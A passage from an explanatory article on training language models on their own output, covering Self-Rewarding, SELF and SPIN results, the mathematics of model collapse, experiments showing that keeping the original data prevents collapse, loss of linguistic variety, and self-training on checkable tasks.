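The Self-Rewarding model's win rate doubled, but its average response also grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552, and the win rates weren't adjusted for length. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people also preferred later versions to a model trained only on the Open Assistant pairs by wider margins, but the judges were the paper's authors. The model's scores on school maths and factual questions fell. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes earlier self-rewarding methods as performing poorly in maths.

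### Where the new information came from

All three methods drew on information from outside the model. In SELF, GPT-4's examples raised Vicuna's GSM8K score from 16.4% to 25.4% before self-training began. The first round of self-training then added 2.3 points, compared with only 0.3 points when GPT-3.5 had written the examples.

Repetition contributed little to SELF's result. When Lu and colleagues used all the new problems in a single round, the model scored 28.4%, compared with 29.6% after three rounds, a difference of about 16 test questions. The filter raised the accuracy of the training answers from 30% to 44%, but it discarded more than half of them, and the trained model gained only 0.8 points. On the 80 general questions written for Vicuna, GPT-4 rated the model trained with SELF above one trained only on GPT-4's revised answers. GPT-4 had also written the feedback examples, so preference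 leakage may have inflated that result.

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN's target responses as human data, but the responses came from UltraChat, which ChatGPT generated. The model trained with SPIN was therefore still learning from a stronger model. Fine-tuning the starting model on this dataset again lowered its average score to 57.2%, so contrasting the target responses with the model's own did help it learn more from the same data.

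SPIN's gains shrank from 2.7 points to 0.2, but this isn't clear evidence of a natural limit because the training settings also changed. The researchers lowered the learning rate for the last two rounds. In the final round, they also raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5, which keeps the model closer to its previous version. Further training on preferences from GPT-4 then added 0.9 points, so the model could still improve with new information.

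In the Self-Rewarding experiment, human rankings helped select the scoring examples. The model's agreement with human rankings on held-out responses rose slightly, from 78.7% before self-training to 81.7% after two rounds. When Yuan and colleagues left out the scoring examples, the model gave most responses the same score and improved much less. The new prompts came from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with extensive human feedback, although the researchers found their own model could also write prompts.

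### How variety disappears

Model collapse is the gradual degradation of models trained on earlier models' output. A simple example uses a normal distribution as the model. In each round, the current distribution produces $n$ samples, and a researcher fits a new distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. Since that mean fits the samples better than the true one does, the variance comes out slightly too low on average:

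$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2,$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the original variance and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance after $k$ rounds. With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance pull this average up. In a typical run, only about 13% would remain.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the variance estimate correct on average, but the variance still shrinks to zero, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. Random changes multiply from round to round, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so collapse can be very slow with large datasets.

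Suresh and colleagues also study a model that only learns how often each word occurs. A word that appears $c$ times in the original data survives $k$ rounds with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-c/k}$. For a word that appears ten times, this lower bound is 63% after ten rounds and about 10% after 100. Once a word is missing from a round's data, this model can't produce it again. A rare kind of task could disappear from instruction data in the same way, although a pretrained language model might be able to generate it again.

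### Keeping the original data

These examples replace all the data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each round's text to everything that came before. They pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and measured the loss on held-out stories:

| Model | First model's loss | Fourth model, data replaced | Fourth model, data kept |
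|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2 design, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2 design, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2 design, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Keeping the data also gave later models more text to train on. To control for this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the original stories with the same amount of generated text. The smallest model's loss still rose, to 2.18, so the original stories made a difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so a fixed source from outside the loop can prevent collapse even if people didn't write it.

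A simpler model, linear regression, suggests why this works. If each round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, round $k$ contributes only one part in $k$ of the total, and its random error adds $1/k^2$ as much as the first round's. The total error can then never exceed

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

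times the first model's.

Other researchers are less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse persists in mixed data unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero. But it compares mixed data with the same amount of real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps growing. Both findings could hold, because mixing could make a model worse without making it steadily worse. *Position* (2025) argues that keeping a fixed proportion of real data is enough to avoid collapse but isn't necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping old data can prevent collapse for well-behaved models, but that some models can still collapse severely.

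### Does this apply to instruction data?

Unlike these experiments, instruction methods start with a pretrained model, run for only a few rounds and filter the output. SELF includes a similar comparison, however. Restarting from the original model and training on GPT-4's examples together with the self-generated data gave 27.7% on GSM8K. Continuing to train on only the newest self-generated data gave 24.9%, barely above the 24.5% from training only on GPT-4's revised answers. Keeping the earlier data therefore seems to matter for instruction data too, though here it may have mainly helped the model retain its ability to criticise and revise.

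Filtering a model's output and restarting from the base model each round don't necessarily preserve variety. In *Break Step* (2026), base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters continued 4,200 prompts in each round. A quality filter kept half of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on that half. The models' vocabulary still became less varied, fastest in the StableLM, Minitron and Granite models and more slowly in the Qwen and SmolLM ones. Each round used the same random seed, so the speeds may differ in ordinary use.

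Models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety in sentence structure as well as vocabulary. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) reports that surface markers become more common while deeper sentence structure disappears. According to *No Model Required* (2026), variety in sentence structure fell fastest in earlier experiments with repeated fine-tuning, and creative tasks suffered most. The paper adds that existing remedies need human-written data in every round, and proposes filtering by a measure of the text's unpredictability instead.

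Using several models may slow the loss. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of data among different numbers of models and trained them repeatedly on their combined output. A single model did best at first, but four did best over ten rounds. These were also small models predicting text, so the best number for training assistants could differ.

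### Checkable tasks

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) examines majority voting as a way for a model to check its own answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. With enough attempts, the right answer wins the vote, so training on the winner can raise accuracy well above 40%. On three of the paper's test datasets, voting was more accurate than a single attempt. But once a model gives the same answer to a question almost every time, the vote matches a single attempt, and training on the winner no longer improves accuracy.

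An answer key or a reliable program can still correct the model after that point. In the filter formula, a perfect check makes $b$ zero, so it removes even errors the model makes with high confidence. Such a check also makes rare successes useful, since training on one correct solution may make the next easier to find.

The check can only select solutions that the model generates, so progress on harder problems depends on whether skills learned from solved problems carry over. Developers can also change the problems, as Autodata does by searching for questions that a strong model can answer and a weaker one can't. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, so a model can still learn a faulty method that happens to produce the right answer.
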